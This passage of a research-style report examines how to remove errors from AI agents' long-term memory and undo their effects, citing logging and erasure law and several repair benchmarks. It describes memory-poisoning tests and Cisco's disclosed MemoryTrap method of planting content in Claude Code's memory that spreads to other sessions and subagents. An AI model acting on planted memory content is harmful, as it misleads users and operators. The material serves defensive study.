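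| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates |
| 19 | Providers, the companies that develop the system or put their name on it | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | Keep the automatic logs under their control for the same minimum |

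These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so these rules wouldn't apply to it, but they would apply to a hiring agent. Suppose a hiring agent wrongly remembers that applicants need a certain certificate and rejects people for lacking it for eight months before anyone discovers the mistake. Under the six-month minimum, the employer could already have deleted the first two months of logs, including the record of where the requirement came from. However, the law also requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose,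 and one could argue that hiring calls for more than six months because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason.

The Act doesn't mention agent memory. A log of applications and decisions would show which people the agent rejected, but not necessarily which stored memory it read or when that memory changed. It seems reasonable to treat a memory change that alters decisions about people as relevant to risk under Article 12, but an operator could read the article more narrowly. An operator that wants to correct slow errors should therefore record memory writes and retrievals whether or not the law requires it.

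The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can limit how long an agent's memory history is kept. Under Article 17, people can have their personal data erased without undue delay on several grounds, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent that its use relies on. The right has exceptions, including data that the organisation must keep under EU or national law and data it needs for legal claims. The GDPR's storage limitation principle also forbids keeping data that identifies people for longer than its purpose requires, even if nobody asks for erasure.

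The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, and the GDPR allows data to be kept when the law requires it. The employer can therefore usually keep the log lines that the AI Act requires for as long as that duty lasts. Beyond that, it needs another reason. The shop has no such duty under the AI Act, so it would need a different reason from the start, such as accounting rules for payment records or a legal claim. The chance that a chat may one day help trace an error is a weaker reason for keeping every customer's messages for years.

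Most designs that reconcile the two duties separate the history's structure from its text. Anthropic's redaction and the tombstones of Infantado and Leroux both work this way. A log can do this from the start if each entry holds only an identifier, a time, the kind of source and links to other entries, and the text is kept in a separate store where the operator can delete it.

If each code in a log's hash chain depends on the full text of a line, deleting the text makes the line impossible to verify. The log therefore stores only a hash of the text, and the chain runs over those hashes. Someone could still guess a short text, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matches. To prevent this, the system adds a long random value to the text before hashing and deletes that value together with the text.

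Snapshots complicate erasure because each one may contain a copy of the data. If the shop saved its whole memory at every write, a customer's address from March could appear in hundreds of snapshots. If it instead stored each entry once and snapshots only referred to it, one deletion would remove the entry from all of them. Git stores content this way, but a commit's identifier depends on its content and history, so removing a sentence from an old commit changes the identifier of every later one. The shop could also encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which would make every copy unreadable, including those in backups. The GDPR doesn't mention this method, and whether it counts as erasure depends on whether anyone could still reasonably recover the text.

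Erasure also has to reach derived memories that contain the person's data. To find them, the operator needs lineage links, the records of what each memory was derived from, which it also uses to repair errors.

They can still conflict. Suppose the customer who wrote "Your colleague told me I have 60 days" asks the shop on 1 May to erase the chat. The message is personal data, but the rule "refunds within 60 days" names nobody, so the shop deletes the message and keeps using the rule. On 2 June the supervisor can still see that write 501 came from a customer's statement at 14:12 on 3 March, and can follow the links to the twelve derived memories. But she can no longer find out whether a colleague promised 60 days, and that colleague may be telling other customers the same thing.

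## Whether a removed error stays removed and correct memories survive

Suppose the supervisor has traced the bad refunds to the rule of 3 March and wants to delete it. Supporters of repair expect that she can remove the error completely and keep the 888 sound memories. Critics expect that the error will survive in a summary, a plan or an open conversation, or that the clean-up will destroy good memories. Several research groups have tested this by putting a known fault into an agent's memory, removing it, and examining what the agent still remembers and does.

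### Removing the bad entry and losing good ones

*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 310 cases set in programming, daily life and office work. In each case, the agent encounters harmful content during an ordinary task, the content may enter its memory, and the researchers later ask the agent to clean up. They ran the cases in 24 configurations, combining two open-source agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models. The repair results cover only the cases in which the harmful content reached memory, on average 84.2% of the total.

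The agent has a harder job than the supervisor, because the researchers don't tell it which entry is bad. They ask it to run a general security check, compare its memories with the trusted files in its workspace, and delete or correct only what it can confirm as unsafe. They also tell it not to clear the whole store. A language model then compares the memory before and after the repair and judges whether the bad content still works as guidance, and whether every memory on a list of required sound ones survives, at least in meaning. Averaged over the 24 configurations, the results were:

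| Outcome of the repair | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Bad content gone, all required memories kept | 56.1% |
| Bad content gone, at least one required memory lost | 30.2% |
| Bad content still there, all required memories kept | 6.4% |
| Bad content still there, at least one required memory lost | 7.3% |

(The last row is calculated from the others.) The agents removed the bad content in 86.3% of cases, but about a third of those removals also destroyed something the user needed. Checking only whether the error was gone would miss that damage.

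The averages combine very different results. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, a memory system that stores linked notes, the agent made a clean repair in 93.3% of cases under the agent program OpenClaw and in 24.0% under Hermes. Since the model and memory system were the same, the difference probably came from the agent program and its connection to the memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 69 points. A company therefore can't predict from the memory product alone how well its agent will repair memory, and has to test the model, memory system and agent program together.

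A case fails whether the repair loses one sound memory or ten, so the test gets harder as the list of required memories grows. If a repair had only a 0.1% chance of wrongly deleting each sound memory, the chance that all of the shop's 888 would survive is about 41% (0.999⁸⁸⁸). The 30.2-point gap therefore shows how often repairs lost sound memories, but not how many they lost. The judging model agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500 verdicts, which is good enough for a gap of this size unless its mistakes are heavily biased in one direction.

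### A score that counts removal, loss and return

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for memory operations, so that agents can use different memory products in the same way. Each entry in the format can carry its source. To test whether this helps a store recover, he uses a benchmark of his own, PurgeBench, which plants 30 bad entries of five classes and scores each clean-up with a measure he calls Recovery-Completeness:

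RC = H(eradication, utility) × resistance

Eradication measures how much of the bad content the clean-up removed, utility measures how much of the useful memory it kept, and resistance measures how well it prevented the error from returning. RC is H, the harmonic mean of eradication and utility, multiplied by resistance. The harmonic mean of two scores a and b is 2ab / (a + b). If a clean-up scores 0.9 on eradication, 0.8 on utility and 0.5 on resistance, H is 1.44 / 1.7, or about 0.85, and RC is about 0.42.

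The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.8 is about 0.85, almost the same as their ordinary average, but the two measures differ more at the extremes. Wiping the whole store removes every error but keeps nothing useful, so it would score 0.5 with an ordinary average and scores zero with the harmonic mean. Doing nothing also scores zero. Multiplying by resistance halves a clean-up's score if its resistance is 0.5, however thorough the clean-up first appeared.

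The best of the seven procedures Munirathinam tested deleted every entry from an untrusted source. It scored 0.64 and cleared four of the five classes. The content detectors of OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, used as a clean-up tool, scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. The guard looks for suspicious phrases and leaked secrets, whereas PurgeBench's entries are plausible false statements, like the refund rule.

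In the fifth class, a false instruction sits inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source. In the shop, this might be "Ms Lee prefers email and has 60 days to return her kettle". Deleting this memory to remove the error would also lose her preference. No automatic procedure that left the rest of the store in place removed any entries of this kind. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets them aside for a person to review, and he suggests cutting out only the false part as future work.

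This class doesn't fully explain the shortfall in the best score. If the five classes were equally large, clearing four of them would give an eradication of 0.8, and with perfect utility and resistance the score would be 0.89. The procedure scored 0.64, so it probably also lost sound memories or let some errors return, but the paper gives only the combined score. Deleting by source can be expected to remove some sound memories. If the shop deleted everything it had learned from customers, it would lose the refund rule along with their addresses.

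These results come from a small test by a single author, who acknowledges that he evaluated his own tool on his own benchmark. The ranking of the methods is still plausible, because a source label can identify normal-looking false statements that a content filter can't.

### What a deleted memory leaves in summaries

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests what remains after a deletion, using pairs of agents to rule out lucky guesses. One agent learned a made-up code, built a summary and then had the original message deleted. The other went through the same steps without ever seeing the code. The researchers then asked each agent for the code in a single plain question.

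The agent that had seen the code ran on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. It reproduced the code exactly in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar names and wording. The agents that had never seen the code always failed. The summary in this test was a word-for-word copy of the records, so the code was certain to survive there. The test therefore measured how easily an ordinary question retrieves what a deletion missed. When the memory held only separate records and no summary, deletion worked every time.

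Models can also recover information without a complete copy of it. In a second experiment, the three parts of the code sat in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. Three small models rebuilt the full code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left one part out of memory, no model gave the full code, though the models often still disclosed the other parts. Similarly, if an agent's memory shows that one customer received a refund on day 45 and another on day 58, the agent might conclude that the shop's refund limit is about 60 days, even after the supervisor has deleted every entry that mentions a limit.

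Deletion worked when the researchers withdrew each summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining records. No agent recovered the code after that. But the source links were complete, and rebuilding only joined the remaining text, so no model could introduce a new mistake. Saleh and colleagues describe this result as an upper limit for such repairs.

They also tested a filter that stops the agent from writing the deleted code back into memory. The filter blocked every such write but did not change the summary. Qwen had revealed the code in 76 cases. In a fresh session, it revealed the code again in 64 of them with the filter on and in all 76 with it off. Writing the code back made no consistent difference to the other two models, Mistral and Phi-3.

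Mistral and Phi-3 at first seemed not to reveal the code, because the scoring program couldn't read the format of their answers. Mistral's raw replies contained the code in 77 of 104 cases, and Phi-3's in 78. A company that tests its agent after a repair could make the same mistake and conclude that the error was gone.

### What it leaves in an open session

Deleting a stored memory also doesn't change a conversation that has already used it. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied what an open session contains, including the transcript, the agent's summaries of it, planned tool calls and the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate calculations so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. By their standard, an agent has forgotten an item if it behaves like an identical agent that never saw it.

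The experiment tested several ways of forgetting with Llama-3.1-8B on 280 episodes from three existing benchmarks. The middle column gives, for each benchmark in turn, the share of episodes in which the item to be forgotten appeared in an answer, tool call or new memory. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the agent had to choose between two nearly identical providers after the user had withdrawn a preference against one of them.

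| What the researchers did | Item still appeared | Agent avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% / 100% / 97% | 100% |
| Deleted the stored record | 86% / 100% / 97% | 100% |
| Told the agent to forget | 38% / 72% / 0% | 100% |
| Removed the source text but kept what the agent had derived from it | 84% / 94% / 39% | 80% |
| Restarted the session without the item | 0% / 0% / 0% | 32% |
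| Replayed the session from just before the item | 0% / 0% / 0% | 32% |

Deleting the record had no effect in a session where the agent had already read it. Telling the agent to forget the item appeared to work better, but mainly because a single question often didn't elicit it. When the researchers asked six different questions, the agent revealed the item in every episode tested on all three benchmarks.

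The provider test measures a preference's influence on the agent's choices when there are no words to search for. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time, which is the rate expected after complete forgetting. After the researchers removed the source text, the agent that had seen the preference still avoided the provider 80% of the time and never mentioned the reason.

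The replay method restores the state from just before the item entered, then repeats every later step with the item taken out and all other inputs unchanged. If a session has T steps and the item entered at step τ, this takes

T − τ + 1

steps. The researchers prove that in the worst case no exact method needs fewer. All states before step τ are the same as the twin's, so the agent can reuse them. Each later state was computed from one that contained the item, and unless somebody knows which parts of the state each step used, nobody can certify any of them as clean. In a session of 100 steps, an item that entered at step 80 takes 21 steps to remove, and one that entered at step 5 takes 96. In the tests, replay processed about a ninth as much text as a full restart, partly because the method knew which later text didn't depend on the item.

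The burden of replay therefore grows with delay, as does that of restoring a snapshot. For the shop's memory, the formula gives 901 of 1,401 writes. Replay also assumes that later inputs would have been the same without the item. Yao and colleagues note that this assumption fails when people would have written something else. The 40 customers who received late refunds would have replied differently to a refusal. Replay suits an error from earlier the same day much better than one from thirteen weeks ago.

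If a support agent's conversations are short, a simpler remedy is for the shop to close every open session after repairing the memory, so that each customer starts a new one from the clean store. This works only if the old sessions don't save a summary on closing, because that summary could bring the error back.

### When deletion is enough

Some evidence favors plain deletion. *MemPoison* deleted the one planted entry from the store, searched the memory again and generated new answers. More than 90% of the answers that the entry had spoiled were then clean, at all three levels of difficulty. The agent started afresh and the planted entry was probably the main thing carrying the error, so deleting it removed the cause.

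Deleting a bad entry after an agent has learned from it repairs less of the damage. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Shang and colleagues in which an agent wrote new skills over several rounds, based on the results of using old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them, with perfect knowledge of which those were, recovered more of it, but not all.

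This may be because the agent spent those rounds learning from bad skills and so never wrote the good ones it would otherwise have had. If so, part of the harm from a slow error is that some memories were never written. Removing or restoring memories can't supply them, so somebody would have to repeat the work.

Lin and colleagues also describe a test in which a user's claim sometimes appeared in agents' notes with more confidence than the user had expressed. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less, so an edit can work when the error is in the note. The four coding agents in the puzzle experiments could freely revise their own notes but still got worse over time, so it probably matters who does the editing and what they know.

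### How planted faults differ from slow errors

Most of these tests use faults that are easier to find and separate than a slow error would be:

| Test | What the researchers planted | What the repair method knew |
|---|---|---|
| MemSecBench | One piece of bad content per case | Trusted files to compare with, but not which entry was bad |
| PurgeBench | 30 entries in one store | The source of each entry |
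| AfterDeleteBench | One code per case | The exact record to delete |
| Yao and colleagues' episodes | One item per session | The exact item and where it entered |
| The shop, for comparison | One rule, which led to twelve more memories over 91 days | Nothing until someone questions a refund |

The age of the errors matters as much as their number. MemSecBench starts the repair from the memory as it stood just after the bad content went in, before the agent has used that content in another task or drawn further lessons from it. Its 56.1% rate of clean repair therefore applies to fresh errors. The sessions of Yao and colleagues ran for only twelve turns after the item entered.

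Slow errors are also mixed more thoroughly into sound memories. PurgeBench treats a false statement inside a true memory as one class out of five, but consolidation routinely produces such memories. The shop's summary might contain five true sentences about customers and a false one about late returns. Its profile of a regular customer might be wrong only about what she can send back.

Gradual errors are harder still to repair, because the entry may contain no false sentence. The agent that rewrote its refund entry eighty times had lost the note that supervisors decide on exceptions. Everything left in the entry could be true, so a tool that removes false statements would find nothing to remove. The repair has to restore the missing condition, and for that the shop needs the raw records or someone who remembers it. Similarly, in one MemSecBench example, a payment instruction is valid until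 30 June, but the stored version omits the date and the agent follows it in July. Restoring the date would fix this, whereas deleting the instruction would be wrong while it is still valid.

In other respects the planted faults are harder to repair than honest mistakes. People wrote many of them to be believed and acted on, and the agents in MemSecBench had to find the bad entry themselves. The supervisor already knows that the limit is 30 days and can tell a repair tool, so she may well do better than 56.1% on the rule itself. Knowing the right limit helps less with the vaguer memories derived from the rule.

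### What each way of correcting errors leaves behind

Recovery-Completeness lets us compare the shop's options on one scale. In the table below, eradication is the share of wrong memories removed and utility is the share of sound memories kept. We assume that the 500 memories written before 3 March were all sound and that no error comes back, so resistance is 1.

| What the shop does | Wrong memories removed | Sound memories kept | Score |
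|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes only the refund rule on 2 June | 1 of 13 | 1,388 of 1,388 | 0.14 |
| Restores the 2 March snapshot on 4 March | 1 of 1 | 500 of 510 | 0.99 |
| Restores the 2 March snapshot on 2 June | 13 of 13 | 500 of 1,388 | 0.53 |
| Repairs selectively with every link recorded | 13 of 13 | 1,388 of 1,388 | 1.00 |
| Repairs selectively with the summary's link missing | 5 of 13 | 1,388 of 1,388 | 0.56 |

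With a single link missing, selective repair scores almost as low as the snapshot. The shop can find what the snapshot lost in the June version, but it doesn't know about the eight wrong memories that the incomplete repair left, and the agent can keep deriving new ones from them. If these new errors halved the resistance, the score would fall to 0.28. In tests by Wang, Yu and colleagues, errors recurred after more than a quarter of selective replay's successes, which suggests that assuming a resistance of 1 is generous.

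The case for restoring a snapshot is strongest when an error is caught within days or the shop has reason to doubt its links. The case for selective repair depends on provenance, which the tests reported here support more than any other practice. Deleting by source was the best procedure in PurgeBench, and following complete links ended all recovery in AfterDeleteBench. But the MemoRepair tests showed that a provenance record has no effect until something acts on it.

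Like the contamination rate, the score counts every memory equally, so a team using it to choose a method should first decide which memories it must keep and which errors it must remove.

These results suggest that users can check a manual memory correction by opening a new session and asking about the subject in several different ways, including a question whose answer depends on the old entry without naming it. Asking once in the same conversation shows very little. Choosing ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" may not be enough, because in the session tests the agent that had only been told to forget still followed the old preference every time.

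Checks before storage can also keep a removed error from coming back after a repair. The filter in AfterDeleteBench recognised only the exact text that the researchers had deleted. Such a filter would stop the shop's agent from storing "refunds within 60 days" again but would accept "returns are fine for up to two months". If the colleague who may have promised 60 days is still telling customers that, the next customer could put the error back within a day.

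## Effects of a bad memory that lie outside the memory store

If every link is recorded, selective repair cleans the shop's memory completely but recovers none of the money. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. Repairing the store corrects only the beliefs. Late correction also requires that the shop can undo the remaining effects or bear them, and researchers have studied this fourth condition much less. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works they examined.

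The effects fall into four groups: actions in other systems, copies passed to other agents or documents, skills trained into model weights, and decisions that people made based on what the agent told them.

### Which actions an agent can take back

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. The examples here come from the shop:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
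|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up an order |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Changing an internal note |
| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Granting store credit that the customer hasn't spent |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Paying money into a customer's bank account |
| Irreversible | Nothing recalls it or makes up for it | Sending a customer's address to a stranger |

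An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The shop's payment records list the date and amount of every refund, so they meet the first condition. But the shop can't take the refunded money back out of a customer's account, and the customer may have spent it.

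Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they marked 115 as irreversible and 31 as restorable. These are draft labels, made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe. The counts don't measure how often agents use each tool.

Undoing an agent's change can destroy work that someone has since done on the same thing. In eight of the paper's tests, a person edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the saved copy erased the person's edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the person's edit if it was in a different paragraph. If both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

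*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a larger test of the same problem, on changes to the software around an agent. Researchers made one change, then a legitimate later one, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched worked in all 300 when the later change affected something else, but in only 159 when both affected the same thing. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more likely it is that a later change will affect the same thing.

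### Compensating for an action or running it again

Compensation means making up for an action with a further one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds this to existing agents. RAC logs every tool call with its inputs and results. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, and otherwise looks for another tool that would do the job. If neither works, it goes through the log from the latest action to the earliest and calls the undo action paired with each. For example, "book flight" is paired with "cancel flight", which needs the confirmation number from the original booking. Developers can specify the pairs, and a language model guesses any that are missing.

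On customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 45% to 91% for ordinary agents, though handing a customer to a human could count as success. The researchers then added three harder scenarios with failures the instructions hadn't mentioned, and ran each three times. SagaLLM, the rival system, plans its steps and their compensations in advance.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC | RAC with GPT-5.4 |
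|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All columns except the last used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The flight scenario is most like the shop's problem because the agent has to undo actions that succeeded, and RAC did worst there. Three runs are too few to show that the stronger model is worse at it.

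RAC also has a dangerous default of assuming that a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensation for that tool. If the shop's refund tool had no paired action, RAC would leave the refunds in place, and the rollback could still look complete.

The tests covered failures in the middle of a task. The shop's 40 refunds all went through, so no failed call would have started a rollback. The shop could still use the same kind of log on 2 June to list the refunds and compensate for each. By then some undo actions may have expired. For example, an airline that cancels a booking for free on the same day may charge for it three months later.

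Repair can also mean rerunning an agent's steps with the corrected memory. Wang, Yu and colleagues accept this for tools with side effects only if someone can reset the tool or compensate for what it did, or if the tool is idempotent, meaning that using it twice has the same effect as using it once, which usually isn't true of payments.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens without such protection. It let a tool complete its action and then dropped the confirmation, so that the agent couldn't tell whether, for example, a charge had gone through. Under normal conditions, agents completed 83.5% of tasks. When the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials that they could otherwise complete. Agents that retried the action duplicated its outside effect in 53.3% of trials.

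The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label attached to each request so that the server can ignore repeats. Keys prevented every duplicate in the three workflows whose servers supported them. Across all twelve workflows, 45.4% of trials still produced duplicates, because most of the servers ignored the keys. The main study used two small open models, but the researchers saw the same gap between normal tasks and recovery in commercial models.

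Restoring an old memory can cause the same trouble. If the shop restores its 2 March snapshot on 2 June, the agent forgets every refund it paid between those dates. Unless it checks the order system, it may pay a customer twice. Ding and colleagues describe a related fault, in which a restored agent words its request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new. The agent may even reuse an approval that someone gave for a single payment.

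The ACRFence system records irreversible effects so that a restored agent receives the old result instead of repeating the action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews ACRFence and similar tools and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services.

The shop can safely re-run its refund decisions if it disconnects the payment tool first. The agent would refuse the 40 late requests this time, and the shop could compare the new decisions with its payment records to find the wrong refunds. It would still have to recover the money separately.

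### Copies in other agents and documents

Suppose the shop's support agent shares its memories with a warehouse agent, which stores "refunds within 60 days" as an entry of its own. An employee also copies the line onto the shop's help page. Repairing the support agent's memory changes neither copy.

In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco discusses MemoryTrap, a method his company found for planting content in Claude Code's memory. The interview presents it as an example of how one bad memory object can reach other sessions, other users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task). Cisco has disclosed the method, and a fix is in place. The interview includes no reports of harm from the method and no account of how far the planted content would spread in practice.

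Unintentional errors can spread the same way. Habler says that an agent that reads another agent's memory inherits its hidden faults along with its contents. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which a bias stored in shared records carried over to later agents, and which found no safe level of contamination.

A company has to find copies before it can correct them. Ding and colleagues say that a deletion must reach every derived copy in every agent that read the original, but that work on shared memory rarely tests this. If the warehouse agent looked up the rule in one shared entry each time instead of storing its own copy, a single correction would reach both agents. If agents must keep copies, the shop can log which agents received each memory and send them any corrections. Habler also recommends provenance records, expiry dates and fast quarantine for shared memory.

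None of this can retrieve a copy that has left the company. The shop can edit its help page, but not a customer's screenshot of it or an email that quotes it. Waghmare and Sufi treat disclosure as irreversible even when the sender can delete the stored message, because readers may remember it. The shop can only send a correction to people who have seen the error.

A copy can also bring the error back with a source that looks more trustworthy. If the agent later reads "60 days" on the help page, it can store the rule again with a company document as its source. A policy of accepting refund rules only from documents would then accept it. The shop should therefore search its own pages for the wrong rule before changing anything else.

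### Skills trained into model weights

Some agents store what they learn by training a model on records of their past work, which changes the model's weights. These changes are often kept in an adapter, a small add-on to a larger model. Deleting a bad record doesn't undo the training that used it.

As part of MemoRepair, Zhao and colleagues took a published adapter that enabled a seven-billion-parameter model to call online services, and declared some of the adapter's training material invalid. They then measured how many later actions still used invalid information (stale use) and how well the model itself suppressed the old material.

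| Repair | Stale use | Suppression of the old material |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Memory store only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Repairing the store alone brought stale use to 0% but left the trained skill almost unchanged. Changing only the weights left stale use at 83.4%, because the agent could still read the old summaries and procedures. Repairing both also brought stale use to 0%. Stale use therefore seems to depend on what the agent can read from the store rather than what it has learned, so a team that measured only stale use would wrongly think that repairing the store was enough.

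Zhao and colleagues changed the weights by training the model further to suppress the invalid material while keeping the rest. This requires a record of which training examples came from the bad source, so missing lineage links are a problem here too. With this method, 84.9% of the repaired skills passed validation. Retraining from scratch on the valid material raised that to 92.5% but took 8.4 times as much computing. They don't claim that either method erases the old material completely.

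If the agent uses an adapter, the shop can take the cruder step of removing it or returning to an older one, but this also discards everything sound the agent has learned since. The agent may then learn the same mistake again from old transcripts. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well repairs last once an agent resumes learning.

### Decisions people made on the agent's word

Software can't undo a conclusion that a person has drawn. Suppose a manager read the agent's summary in April, decided that customers liked the generous returns, and ordered more stock. Or suppose a customer bought a present in May because the agent had told her that she had 60 days to return it. Selective replay corrects only the last answer in a conversation, so neither of them would see a correction.

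A shop whose agent gave people wrong answers because of a bad memory can tell them and let them decide again, which requires a record of who received which answer. Notifying people works best while the decision can still be changed. For example, a manager can cancel an order that hasn't shipped. An employer whose agent wrongly rejected applicants for eight months can write to them, but somebody else may have the job by then.

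People also disagree about how to repair harm. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare plans for recovering from harm caused by an agent. In 1,130 comparisons, people tended to prefer quick, targeted plans to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair of plans, agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One customer might accept an apology for being told the wrong return period, while another would expect the shop to honour it. A company therefore can't leave this last step, the repair, to a fixed procedure.

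### Whether delay puts the harm beyond recall

Optimists hold that such harm stays correctable as long as a company limits and logs what its agent may do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions beforehand and requiring explicit permission for any that nobody can compensate for. On this view, the harmful actions that still get through are small or reversible. If each action also links back to the memories behind it, as Ding and colleagues propose, the shop gets a list of 40 refunds that it can afford to write off.

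Asking people to approve an agent's actions takes their time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs and found that their rules would have stopped the agent for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. They didn't test whether people would approve the right actions.

Pessimists reply that limits on single actions do little against slow errors, which do their harm through many small actions that each look acceptable. They also point out that time turns reversible effects into permanent ones. Suppose the shop pays refunds as store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, and customers spend it after 14 days. With the 40 wrong refunds spread evenly over 91 days, the outcome depends on when someone finds the error:

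| Error found after | Wrong refunds so far | Still possible to cancel | Already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 30 days | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| 91 days | 40 | 6 | 34 |

After two weeks, the number the shop can cancel stops growing, while the number it can no longer cancel rises every day. In general, if people can undo an action for w days and find the error after T days, where T is longer than w, they can undo only w/T of the harm. Here that is 14/91, or about 15%.

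The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. The tests of later edits show why delay makes undoing harder, but they used one or two changes in quick succession, and none of the studies followed an agent's real effects for weeks. The optimists' evidence has the same gap, because RAC and UndoBench tested faults that appeared during the task.

Faster detection helps most with actions that people can undo for a limited time, such as granting store credit. It can't help the first patient who receives a wrong dose, so however good the agent's logs are, a hospital needs a person to check each dose against a source other than its memory.
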